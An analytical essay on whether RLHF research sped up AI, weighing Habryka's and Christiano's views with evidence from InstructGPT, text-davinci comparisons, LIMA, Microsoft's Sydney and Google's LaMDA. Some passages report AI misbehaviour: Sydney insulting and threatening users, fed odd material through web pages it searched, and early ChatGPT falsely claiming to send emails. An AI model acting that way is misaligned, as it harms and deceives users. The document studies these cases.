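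Her post also shows that the profit objection was circulating by March 2021, since she thought it worth answering. She thanked Christiano for comments on earlier drafts, so he had probably seen the objection. This makes it more believable that Habryka was arguing the point then, but doesn't confirm what he said. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering the details, and noted that some of the discussions were online, where people could check them.

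Habryka believed that an earlier warning could have changed what people did. He thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, cared about safety and would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Neither was reporting anything Schulman had said.

People could also have inferred the direction from published results. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short article written soon after the InstructGPT paper, predicted that the method would be a big deal and recommended it even to researchers who cared only about capabilities, because an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters had performed as well as GPT-3 with 175 billion. A model that small is much cheaper to run, so a reader could see why a company might want the technique without knowing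 anything about chatbots.

People at OpenAI had already acted on a similar expectation, since they would hardly have begun applying RLHF to the company's commercial service if they had expected it to make the service worse.

### Habryka's revision of his own estimate

On 1 February 2023, Reuters reported the UBS estimate of 100 million users. Habryka posted the link and wrote that he had raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. That would take it from about $10 billion to about $15 billion. He had given such an outcome "some decent probability" but had not expected anything so radical.

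Habryka had argued for two years that RLHF would remove a bottleneck. He made his first estimate nearly two months after the launch, when everybody knew that ChatGPT was a success, and he later thought even that was too low. His correction was small compared with the errors of OpenAI's staff, who had guessed before the launch, but it shows that he could believe the bottleneck argument without knowing how large the effect would be. He may also have corrected too far, because the UBS figure may have been up to three times too high.

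The warnings written before the launch don't help establish the size of the effect either. Critch gave no estimate, and the article on InstructGPT gave a number only for the model's efficiency. Cotra considered the size and thought the effect would probably be too small to matter.

### How much a correct direction proves

The bottleneck argument applies to most research that makes AI systems do what their owners want, because owners will usually pay for that. Critch wrote that companies need robustness to release AI products, and that multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by interacting, would help them deploy fleets of machines. He expected interpretability, the study of how models reach their decisions, to become a "crucial bottleneck" for product development at many companies. Including preference learning, four of the ten fields had a clear commercial use,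 but only preference learning contributed to anything like ChatGPT within two years.

Christiano's own research is another example. He had expected debate and decomposition, two methods of helping people judge answers they could not judge alone, to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he later said his estimate of the model size needed was off by a factor of about 100. Companies would pay for reliable answers to hard questions, so a researcher using the bottleneck argument in 2020 would have predicted a commercial gain from debate as confidently as from RLHF. That researcher would have been right that the gain was positive if the method worked, but could not have known that it would not work for years.

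This limits how much credit a critic should get for being right about the direction. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate it. To find the odds that a critic had real insight, take the odds before the result and multiply them by

P(correct direction, given insight) / P(correct direction, given no insight).

Suppose a critic with insight always gets the direction right. A critic without insight who tosses a coin is right half the time, so one correct answer doubles the odds that a critic has insight. But if nine in ten safety techniques make AI more useful, a critic who always predicts a commercial gain is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about each technique. One correct answer then raises the odds by only about 11%.

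A correct prediction should get more credit if well-informed people predicted the opposite. Habryka's account suggests that they did, since he describes whether RLHF was removing a bottleneck as the main disagreement between its supporters and critics. But he remembers Christiano arguing that RLHF was unlikely to have as large an effect as it later had, which is a claim about size. Cotra accepted that her proposals overlapped with commercial incentives. In these exchanges, the two sides largely agreed that RLHF would make AI more useful to companies, and they disagreed about whether the effect would be large enough to matter.

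Habryka's claim is more specific than Critch's, which could make it better evidence of foresight. He singled out RLHF, arguing that it offered flexible control and that uncontrolled output was what held chatbots back. Those reasons do not apply equally to other techniques. If his comments from 2021 and 2022 give those reasons and rank RLHF above other safety work, he foresaw a good deal more than the direction. In the 2023 discussion he suggested going back through the old comments but did not quote any.

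## The view that the alignment technique added little

Paul Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had made a great impression, but he did not think RLHF deserved much of the credit or the blame. In January 2023 he wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the technique was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could do much to reduce the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought that by then so many people would have reasons to develop it that his early work would make little difference.

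He also argued that, unless the details of a case show otherwise, people should assume safety research accounts for only a small part of total AI progress. His reasons were that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, that they are not trying to speed it up, and that each extra researcher in an area tends to add less than the one before. This assumption is a sensible starting point for an average project but a poorer guide to RLHF, because critics such as Habryka had singled out the technique as something companies would pay for.

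### Public access and the perception gap

OpenAI's earlier models were tools for developers, but Christiano pointed out that the company had trained ChatGPT to talk to end users as an assistant and had made it much easier to try. Most people had not followed the progress since GPT-3, or realised how good GPT-3 was, so the chatbot amazed them and the news spread. He attributed any large gain in capability over GPT-3 mostly to improvements unrelated to RLHF. On this account, the launch showed people what language models could already do, and Christiano thought they would have found out sooner or later, probably with GPT-4 if not with ChatGPT.

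OpenAI's experience supports much of this view. InstructGPT had caused no sensation among developers, so tuning alone was not enough. Schulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that a chat interface on text-davinci-003, an RLHF-tuned model released just before ChatGPT, would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. That model was good at writing and poetry, but worse at getting facts right and at recognising what it did not know.

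Easy access probably wasn't enough on its own either, since an untuned model would have answered the public's questions with more questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untuned model on a chat page attracts 50,000 people, a tuned model that only developers can reach attracts another 50,000, and a tuned model on a chat page attracts a million. Removing either the tuning or the chat page then loses 950,000 users, or 95% of the total. The two shares add up to 190% because most of the users come only when both are present.

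Christiano objected that many other things had affected AI investment, such as OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders and Microsoft's willingness to invest. He said Habryka's reasoning would give them shares of credit adding up to far more than the total. Another commenter replied that such shares often add up to more than the total. For example, if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for all of it. The commenter is right that shares can add up this way, so showing how much access mattered does not show that OpenAI could have done without RLHF. That conclusion depends on Christiano's claim that imitation would have produced nearly the same assistant.

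Schulman gave this claim qualified support. He said that an outsider with permission to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but that doing so would have been "non-trivial". One round of training on conversations written by people would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting even good human-written text perfectly. People would have had to repeatedly edit the model's own answers and train it on the corrections. This process would not need a reward model, but Schulman said it looks a bit more like reinforcement learning.

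Some researchers use "RLHF" only for optimising a model against a reward model, while others include training it on its own most highly rated answers, which is how OpenAI made text-davinci-002. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement on that model. Both models are products of RLHF under the broader definition, so the comparison can't show how well a company would have done without either technique.

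Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* dates GPT-4's release to 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on the same date without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT's launch brought the public's surprise forward by about three and a half months. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, released its chatbot Claude on the same day as GPT-4, although it may have hurried because of ChatGPT.

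GPT-4 would still have astonished people in the spring without the ChatGPT launch. This is better evidence that the launch added little than that RLHF did, because OpenAI used human feedback on GPT-4 too. Schulman recalls that the first tuned versions used everything the company had built for its instruction-following models. They excited everyone who saw them, though they made things up and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged" answers. Both products would have been different without RLHF, and nobody knows how the public would have received a GPT-4 tuned by imitation alone.

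### The efficiency argument

Habryka remembers Christiano inferring, before the launch, that RLHF was probably not a bottleneck because capabilities researchers were not working on it. In his reply, Christiano neither confirmed nor denied having said this. He said his position was that people were "definitely" going to develop RLHF sooner or later, and that his group had done it before it was a big deal commercially.

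*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the general principle. It argues that markets approach efficiency only when competition is heavy and people with the relevant information put in effort. It adds that few machine-learning researchers worked at the cutting edge, and that they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT.

For example, suppose someone in 2021 gave RLHF a 30% chance of being the bottleneck, and thought capabilities researchers had a 5% chance of working on it even if it was not. In a crowded industry, those researchers would be perhaps 95% likely to work on a real bottleneck, so finding none of them working on RLHF should cut the estimate from 30% to about 2%. In a field of a few laboratories, that likelihood might be only 40%, and the estimate should fall only to about 21%.

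ChatGPT's success doesn't directly refute the efficiency argument, because Christiano can say that the bottleneck was access and not RLHF. But that explanation weakens the argument in another way. A free chat page costs less to build than a new training method and is easier to think of. If the lack of one was holding back such a popular product, then people who cared about products had overlooked that too, even at the company that owned the model. Under either explanation, the lack of interest in the bottleneck was a poor guide to its value.

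A narrower claim about timing still holds. A company has little reason to refine a model that is too weak to sell, so it may adopt a method like RLHF only once its models are good enough to make the method profitable. OpenAI earned little from its instruction-tuned models in 2022, so Christiano's "right now" fairly described the company's finances when he wrote it. It would have been a bad forecast, because by October 2023 OpenAI was earning its entire 2022 revenue roughly every eight days.

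### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano thought that someone else would probably have developed RLHF. He pointed to Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have made that move even without RLHF, and would then have built ChatGPT or something equally good. Schulman told the podcast that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him and that he redirected his team after GPT-3, which fits Christiano's explanation for the move. Schulman had also invented PPO, the algorithm used in InstructGPT's last training stage. But he worked at the company where Irving, Christiano and their colleagues had spent years building the tools for tuning language models on human judgments. Habryka, who thought Schulman cared about safety, was unimpressed by the example and said that RLHF teams at organisations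 without a link to Christiano would be better evidence.

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Another leading laboratory was therefore building a conversational assistant by a similar method before it could have copied ChatGPT. But the group behind Sparrow included Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on language models at OpenAI, and DeepMind had also been a partner in the 2017 paper. Sparrow is good evidence that the method would have kept developing if OpenAI had dropped it in 2021, but weak evidence about whether anyone would have come up with it if alignment researchers had never worked on it.

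Anthropic has the same difficulty. Habryka set Anthropic aside because a substantial part of its staff had come from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was Christiano's manager in 2017. Christiano was thinking of starting with simulated feedback, and Amodei persuaded him to use feedback from real people from the start.

Google built two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. According to one commenter, it trained the early 2022 version of LaMDA without RLHF. Schulman described these systems as more like base models specialised for chat, which were good at playing a character for fun but could not have helped him rewrite code. Christiano had said that if people did not adopt RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well. Google's experience suggests that its alternative did not work as well, though its models and aims also differed from OpenAI's.

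None of these laboratories clearly discovered the method independently. That is weaker evidence against Christiano than it seems, because OpenAI published the method in 2017 and described improvements to it in later papers. Other laboratories could read those papers or hire the people who wrote them, so they had little reason to invent the method again, even if they were capable of it.

If others would soon have developed RLHF, Christiano's work also did less good than he had hoped, as he acknowledged. He thought the most compelling argument against his impact was that most of the follow-up work he wanted to build on RLHF did not work well on GPT-3. He could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suit smaller models.

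### What hindsight would have been worth

John Schulman said in an interview after leaving OpenAI that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built something at GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's web summary, *John Schulman*. His example was nanoGPT, a program for training language models that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine. The site gives the remark in two slightly different wordings, so only its substance is reliable.

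Later work gives a rough idea of how much hindsight helps, at least for small models. In a public contest, volunteers compete to train a language model to a fixed standard in the least time, starting from one the size of the smallest GPT-2. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Each record was a new version of the training code, and together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Willison (2026) reports a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, the author of nanoGPT, that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that he can now beat its test scores for about $73. That 600-fold saving overstates the value of hindsight, because some of it comes from chips that did not exist in 2019.

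If the 31-fold saving applied to GPT-3, training it would have taken about 117 petaflop/s-days instead of 3,640. But the smallest GPT-2 has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, and a trick that speeds up training for a small model may help a large one less. Schulman's claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it at the scale he was talking about.

The remark helps Christiano because it implies that ideas were scarcer than money or equipment. Many groups could have afforded to look for the ideas, so no single laboratory was essential. The difficulty for him is that nobody built such a model in 2018 or 2019, at OpenAI or anywhere else, even though it was within reach of a few people and would have been worth billions of dollars.

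Full hindsight would also include knowing how to turn the model into an assistant. Christiano had that idea in mid-2017, but he set aside his first trial with a language model. Even people who had the right idea could take years to find out that it worked. Christiano said that he and Habryka disagree in general because he thinks fundamentals matter more, while Habryka sees technology as "more contingent and random". The absence of a GPT-3.5 in 2019 fits Habryka's view better.

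### A few days of progress and a sharper jump

Long after publishing the post, Christiano added a footnote because readers had interpreted it in very different ways. He said he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He thought it wrong to dismiss this, but he did not consider bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week to be a major harm, because people in 2018 were not doing much in any given week to reduce the risk.

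The guess covers only one man's contribution, so it doesn't estimate the effect of RLHF as a whole. The figures he and Habryka exchanged for the ChatGPT launch were in weeks. The guess also includes his work on training language models. He told Habryka that the main argument that he had done harm was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all.

He also doubted that holding back RLHF would have made anyone safer. He thought it did not seem to add capabilities directly relevant to risk, and sped up AI only indirectly, by making it more useful. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reaches a different conclusion about alignment work because he thinks the main threat is the power that artificial superintelligence would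 confer, whether or not it escaped human control. He thinks much alignment work brings that power closer, which would make AI's greater usefulness part of the danger.

Christiano's remaining argument was that avoiding RLHF would lead to a sharper jump later. People would underestimate AI for longer and invest less, which would slow progress for a time, but once they realized their mistake, spending would grow faster from a lower base. He would much rather see the first training run for AI that transforms society cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If the largest run today costs $100 million and each generation of models costs three times as much as the last, developers would pass through about four generations on the way to $10 billion but only about two on the way to $1 billion. Christiano valued the extra generations because he believed that most of the useful safety work would happen when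 researchers could study systems close to being dangerous. He estimated that these effects would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. Someone who put more weight on early theoretical work, or on giving governments time to act, would value the delay more highly.

The reaction to ChatGPT is good evidence that such a gap can build up and then close suddenly, but it is less clear that research on RLHF prevents this. OpenAI had already been selling instruction-tuned models for ten months, and the gap stayed open until the company let the public try one for free on a web page.

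## How much of the reception came from human-feedback training

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had already tested part of this question by comparing GPT-3 on its own, with a carefully written prompt, after tuning to imitate good answers, and after further tuning with reinforcement learning. Each step improved the answers. Christiano thought the step from imitation to reinforcement learning was small, while Habryka thought it decided whether a company had a product.

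### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors compared the answers and preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. The prompt was probably a good one, since two of the researchers had each spent an hour competing to find it. The contractors even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

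People preferred the small model's answers because it did what they asked, not because it had become more knowledgeable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common falsehoods, it did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size. The larger InstructGPT models improved on facts as well as on following instructions. On tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

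In the result most relevant to the dispute, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the model tuned by imitation alone about 73% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well. But a win rate measures how often people preferred a model's answers, not how strongly. A model whose answers are always slightly clearer can win most comparisons without being much more useful.

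InstructGPT was also trained on more human work than the imitation model, which learned from demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. InstructGPT used those demonstrations and rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. OpenAI might have closed some of the gap between the two models by paying contractors to write more demonstrations. The contractors' personal tastes do not explain the result, because a separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors did.

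The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. The researchers tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN model won only 30% of comparisons against the model that had imitated the contractors' demonstrations, and the T0 model won 27%. The imitation model had been trained on only 13,000 demonstrations, and none of the three models used reinforcement learning. The researchers thought the public collections did worse because they favour tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A good part of the value of human feedback came from finding out what people would ask for.

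### Ten months on sale to developers

Developers' modest response to OpenAI's tuned models in 2022 is the best natural experiment available, but it tests something slightly different from what people usually assume.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) use OpenAI's documentation in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* to describe how the company tuned each model it sold. OpenAI used the same supervised method for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-001, an InstructGPT model based on GPT-3. It used reinforcement learning against a reward model only for text-davinci-003.

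Developers therefore spent nearly the whole year with models tuned by a form of imitation. Their lukewarm response shows that a fairly good assistant, sold by the word to programmers, does not become a sensation. It is very little evidence of how they would have responded to RLHF proper, which they had for only two days before ChatGPT drew attention away.

The developer market was also different. A developer pays for each use and builds a product on the model, and the product's customers may never learn which model it uses. Christiano mentioned in passing that applications of language models were making hundreds of millions of dollars. Habryka thought that Jasper, a writing tool for marketers, had mattered much less than ChatGPT because it had far fewer users. Jasper charged for its service, so its smaller audience fits the view that price and purpose mattered a lot, whatever the quality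 of the model.

### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

Ye and colleagues tested six of OpenAI's models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task, including judging the sentiment of reviews, finding names in a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For every model except the original GPT-3, they tried three prompts per task, with and without worked examples.

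The researchers found that text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks, and worse on classifying sentiment and on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 331 items about laptops, which asked for the reviewer's opinion of a particular feature, text-davinci-002 got 86.4% right with no examples in the prompt and text-davinci-003 got 83.8%. The difference of about eight items disappeared when the prompt included three examples. They concluded that RLHF makes a model's responses more human-like but does little to improve its performance on such tasks.

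This probably doesn't contradict the InstructGPT paper, where reinforcement learning won 73% of comparisons, though it seems to. Ye and colleagues tested the kind of gradeable task that made up less than a fifth of customers' requests, while Ouyang and colleagues measured which answers people liked across all requests. Both results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model uses the abilities it already has. Customers who wanted to sort reviews into positive and negative had no reason to pay for text-davinci-003, but someone who wanted a letter or a poem might have noticed the difference at once.

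Tuning even lowered performance on some tasks. The untuned code-davinci-002, from which OpenAI made text-davinci-002, scored 92.9% on the laptop items without examples and 97% with three. Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 items, so its lead is uncertain, but they found a similar pattern on several other tasks.

The original GPT-3, an untuned model, mostly stopped giving usable answers when Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts. Unlike researchers, ordinary people typing into a web page don't know to add such a word. This is good evidence that a free chat page running an untuned model would have disappointed the public, and that some kind of tuning was necessary.

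Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is a flawed test of reinforcement learning because of the choice of tasks and because human ratings influenced both models. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two, and commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suggested that it had used different training data.

Users who commented there had different impressions. One had repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 to write dialogue, run a few small Turing tests with it and found the results unimpressive, but tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and very quickly thought it better at conversation. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying and with a worse interface. These impressions are compatible, because the noticeable improvement could have come between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. A third user thought that a journalist or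 investor would find an RLHF model and a rough mixture of imitation and clever prompts equally exciting, but nobody reported having tested this.

### What conversation added

The people who built ChatGPT gave much of the credit to conversational data and ease of use rather than to the algorithm. Fedus told Heaven that his team had not wanted to present ChatGPT as a big advance on InstructGPT, since the main change was some added conversational data, which turned out to have "a big positive impact". Schulman said that the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' comparison of text-davinci-003 with the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold to developers. He thought ChatGPT was easier to use because it guessed people's intentions better and let them get what they wanted by going back and forth.

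Leike said that raters rewarded the model for asking a follow-up question when a request was unclear, making plain that it was an AI system, and not claiming abilities it lacked. The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which soon became a joke, emerged because raters happened to rank answers containing it highly, not because the company had deliberately added it. Agarwal said that the model had likewise learned to refuse many requests from training on people's preferences.

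Those accounts make it hard to separate the effects of the chat window and the tuning. Schulman had found that contractors judged answers more easily when they could picture a helpful robot, and that the resulting model had a more coherent personality. So building a chat product improved the training data, and the training made the product worth using. If OpenAI had tested a chat window on text-davinci-002, the result would have understated how much conversation contributed, because that model lacked the conversational tuning.

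None of this requires reinforcement learning. The conversational data included both example replies to imitate and rankings of replies, and Fedus did not say which helped more.

### How far imitation can go

Elsewhere in his interview with Patel, Schulman gave an example that lends some support to his claim that repeated supervised fine-tuning could have come close to ChatGPT. Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent emails or offered to call an Uber. OpenAI collected roughly 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it could not do such things and mixed them in with the rest of the data. The model then acknowledged many other limits that the examples had not covered. If 30 examples could fix such a general fault, a company without RLHF could have fixed many faults by hand.

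But it would first have had to read a great many of the model's answers to notice them. Leaving out the reward model would have saved engineering work, but people would still have had to judge answers.

The best result for imitation came from *LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), largely at Meta. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning or preference data. People judged its answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time. Adding 30 example conversations made it much better at dialogue. The researchers conceded that their model was less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could still produce a weak answer.

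LIMA is stronger evidence for Christiano's claim about ordinary answers than anything from 2022. Counting ties as wins makes the model look better, but it was still competitive with a system trained using OpenAI's full procedure. The result benefits from some hindsight, since by 2023 people had seen ChatGPT and knew what a good assistant sounded like, while a team choosing 1,000 examples in 2021 would have had to guess. The researchers acknowledged that the model lacked robustness, which is also the weakness Habryka cared about, since he saw the bottleneck as rare disastrous answers rather than typical ones.

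Developers went beyond imitation once they had the choice. In 2024, Patel pointed out that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons between the two. Schulman attributed most of the rise to work done after the base model was complete, including better data, more data, different kinds of annotation and more rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use. These are all tuning in the broad sense, and his list does not put reinforcement learning above the rest.

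### Sydney as a test case

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the closest thing to a public trial of a strong chat model without full RLHF, though it is not certain that Bing lacked it. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* reported from the launch event in February 2023 that Microsoft would say only that the underlying model was more advanced than ChatGPT's GPT-3.5. Talking to Bing was similar to talking to ChatGPT, but Bing knew far more about current events because it could search the web. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of it.

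That makes the case more striking than when Habryka first raised it. Microsoft had a better base model than OpenAI had used, a similar interface and a search engine, but its chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened people. If the base model and the chat page had been nearly all that mattered, Bing's chatbot should have been the better product.

Gwern, who made the guess about the training that Habryka relied on, proposed a mechanism. A model trained to imitate conversations learns mostly from ones that go well, and it gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes. Once it writes something strange, that text becomes part of the conversation, and the model is likely to continue with more of the same. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and penalizes the strange ones.

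Small differences of this kind add up over a long exchange. Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance of starting to misbehave at each turn and never recovers. The chance that it is misbehaving is about 10% after five turns and 45% after 30. If a second chatbot starts misbehaving equally often but has a 50% chance of recovering at each turn, the share of conversations in which it is misbehaving settles at about 4%, however long people talk. The two would look almost identical in a comparison of single answers. This may also explain why Microsoft responded to Sydney by limiting conversation length, which reduces the damage without retraining.

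It is unclear whether Microsoft did without RLHF. Sarah Bird, who led its engineering work on responsible AI, said at the time that her team had the model play a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations with Bing, used it to label the results according to guidelines written for human experts, and adjusted the system accordingly. She mentioned fine-tuning, but not people comparing answers. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that it would take time to reduce the inaccurate and bizarre responses. But Microsoft staff have since described an effort in which hundreds of workers chose between pairs of answers from the company's version of GPT-4, which is RLHF.

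The interpretation depends on when the workers made their choices. If they made them before February 2023, Sydney was an RLHF model that Microsoft had trained badly, and it isn't evidence against imitation. If they made them later, Microsoft fixed its chatbot the way Habryka had predicted it would need to. Bing's later behaviour, which was much more like ChatGPT's, fits the second possibility better but doesn't rule out the first.

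Others offered explanations that did not involve skipping RLHF. In a column republished by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, discussed a list of possibilities by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Microsoft might have found a strict filter too annoying in a search engine, switched the filter off during a limited release to learn what could go wrong, or expected instructions in the prompt to be enough. Marcus added that Microsoft might have tried to attach OpenAI's existing RLHF training to a newer model and found that it did not work.

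The objection that Microsoft simply trained Sydney badly is serious. The company was hurrying to beat Google and had perhaps two and a half months after ChatGPT's launch to turn a prototype into a product. A rushed team could have produced poor results with any method. Sydney could also search the web for articles about itself, so users could feed it strange material by writing web pages. Habryka replied to a similar point that users of the forum 4chan had attacked ChatGPT too, with much less disastrous results, but ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so they could not feed it material this way.

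In a sense, though, the hurry is part of the argument for RLHF. A company could do supervised fine-tuning quickly, while OpenAI had spent years building the tools and collecting the judgments for something better. Sydney is reasonable evidence that hasty imitation produces an unstable chatbot, but poor evidence about imitation done as carefully as Schulman had in mind. Habryka's description of the result as economically unviable goes too far, since Microsoft kept the product going with restrictions.

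### Dividing the credit

The table sets the systems side by side.

| System | Base model | Tuning | Chat interface | Free to the public | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None | No | No | Developers and businesses |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Imitation of demonstrations and top-rated answers | No | No | Developers and businesses, with no public sensation |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of demonstrations and top-rated answers | No | No | Developers and businesses, with no public sensation |
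| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Reinforcement learning with a reward model | No | No | On sale for two days before ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of conversations, then reinforcement learning with a reward model | Yes | Yes | A million users in five days |
| Bing chatbot, at launch | Early GPT-4 | Imitation, with RLHF in dispute | Yes | Yes, in a limited release | Microsoft soon restricted the length of conversations |

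ChatGPT differed from the models developers had used for most of 2022 in its reinforcement learning, conversational data, interface and price. Comparing it with a free, carefully tuned chatbot without RLHF would show how much of the reception came from human-feedback training, but no company released one to the public in 2022. Google's LaMDA might have come closest, but Google had not opened it to everyone.

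The problem of shares adding up to more than the whole gets worse with more ingredients. Suppose there are three: a strong base model, tuning on human feedback of any kind, and a free chat page. With new invented numbers, all three together attract a million people, and the other combinations attract the numbers below.

| Ingredients present | Users |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Strong model only | 20,000 |
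| Tuning only | 0 |
| Chat page only | 20,000 |
| Strong model and tuning | 50,000 |
| Strong model and chat page | 100,000 |
| Tuning and chat page | 50,000 |
| All three | 1,000,000 |

Without the tuning, the product loses 900,000 of its 1 million users, so the tuning appears to be responsible for 90% of the total. Without the strong model it loses 950,000, or 95%, and it loses the same number without the chat page. These shares add up to 280% because each one includes the users who come only when all three are present.

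The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a method that makes the shares add up to 100%. It adds the ingredients one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when added. Of the six orders here, tuning adds nothing in the two where it comes first, 30,000 users in the two where it comes second, and 900,000 in the two where it comes last, for an average of 310,000. The strong model and the chat page average 345,000 each. Tuning's share falls from 90% to 31%, although the facts are the same. Someone deciding how to divide a bonus might want the 31%, but someone asking whether the research sped up AI needs to know what would have happened without it.

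Even the 90% figure is wrong for RLHF in particular, because a company without RLHF would have tuned its model in some other way. If the best available imitation learning, on the same chat page with the same base model, had attracted 900,000 people, RLHF would be responsible for 100,000 of the million users, or 10%, and Christiano would be right that the effect would have been very similar. If it had attracted 500,000, RLHF would be responsible for half, the minimum Habryka claimed.

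We cannot tell from tests of answer quality which estimate is closer to the truth, because people heard about ChatGPT from one another. If a slightly worse chatbot had led each user to recruit 10% fewer new users, the tenth round of new users would have been only about 35% as large. A small difference in quality could therefore have made a large difference to the launch, even if most users would have found the answers produced by imitation nearly as good. But OpenAI could have released a worse chatbot, watched how people used it, corrected its mistakes and had a much better one within months, so an early shortfall of 65% might have become a delay. Habryka's estimate of half is plausible for the launch alone, but a figure closer to Christiano's seems more likely over a year or two.

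## How rivals responded and how much investment that added

Within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google was moving staff off other projects to work on AI products. Within four months, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Baidu and Anthropic had each released a chatbot or a new language model. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI, because he thought it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. His estimate covers only money that rivals would not have spent anyway, and several of them had been working on similar products for years.

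### Google

In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and its successors. Google described the chatbot Meena in January 2020 and the more capable LaMDA in May 2021, but released neither to the general public. Two of Meena's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, pressed for a release. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. From August 2022, Google let some people try LaMDA in an app that restricted them to a few kinds of conversation.

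LaMDA made mistakes and could produce offensive text, and Google executives worried about "reputational risk", according to Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red' amid the rising popularity* (2022). A good chatbot also threatened Google's advertising income, which was $208 billion in 2021, or 81% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Android Authority's *Google might be hitting the panic button to protect Search from ChatGPT* explains that people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on advertising links. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, who led the Google Brain laboratory, also told The New York Times that chatbots were "not something that people can use reliably on a daily basis".

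At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had been working on LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, defended the company's caution. According to CNBC, Dean argued that Google had more to lose from wrong answers than a small start-up did.

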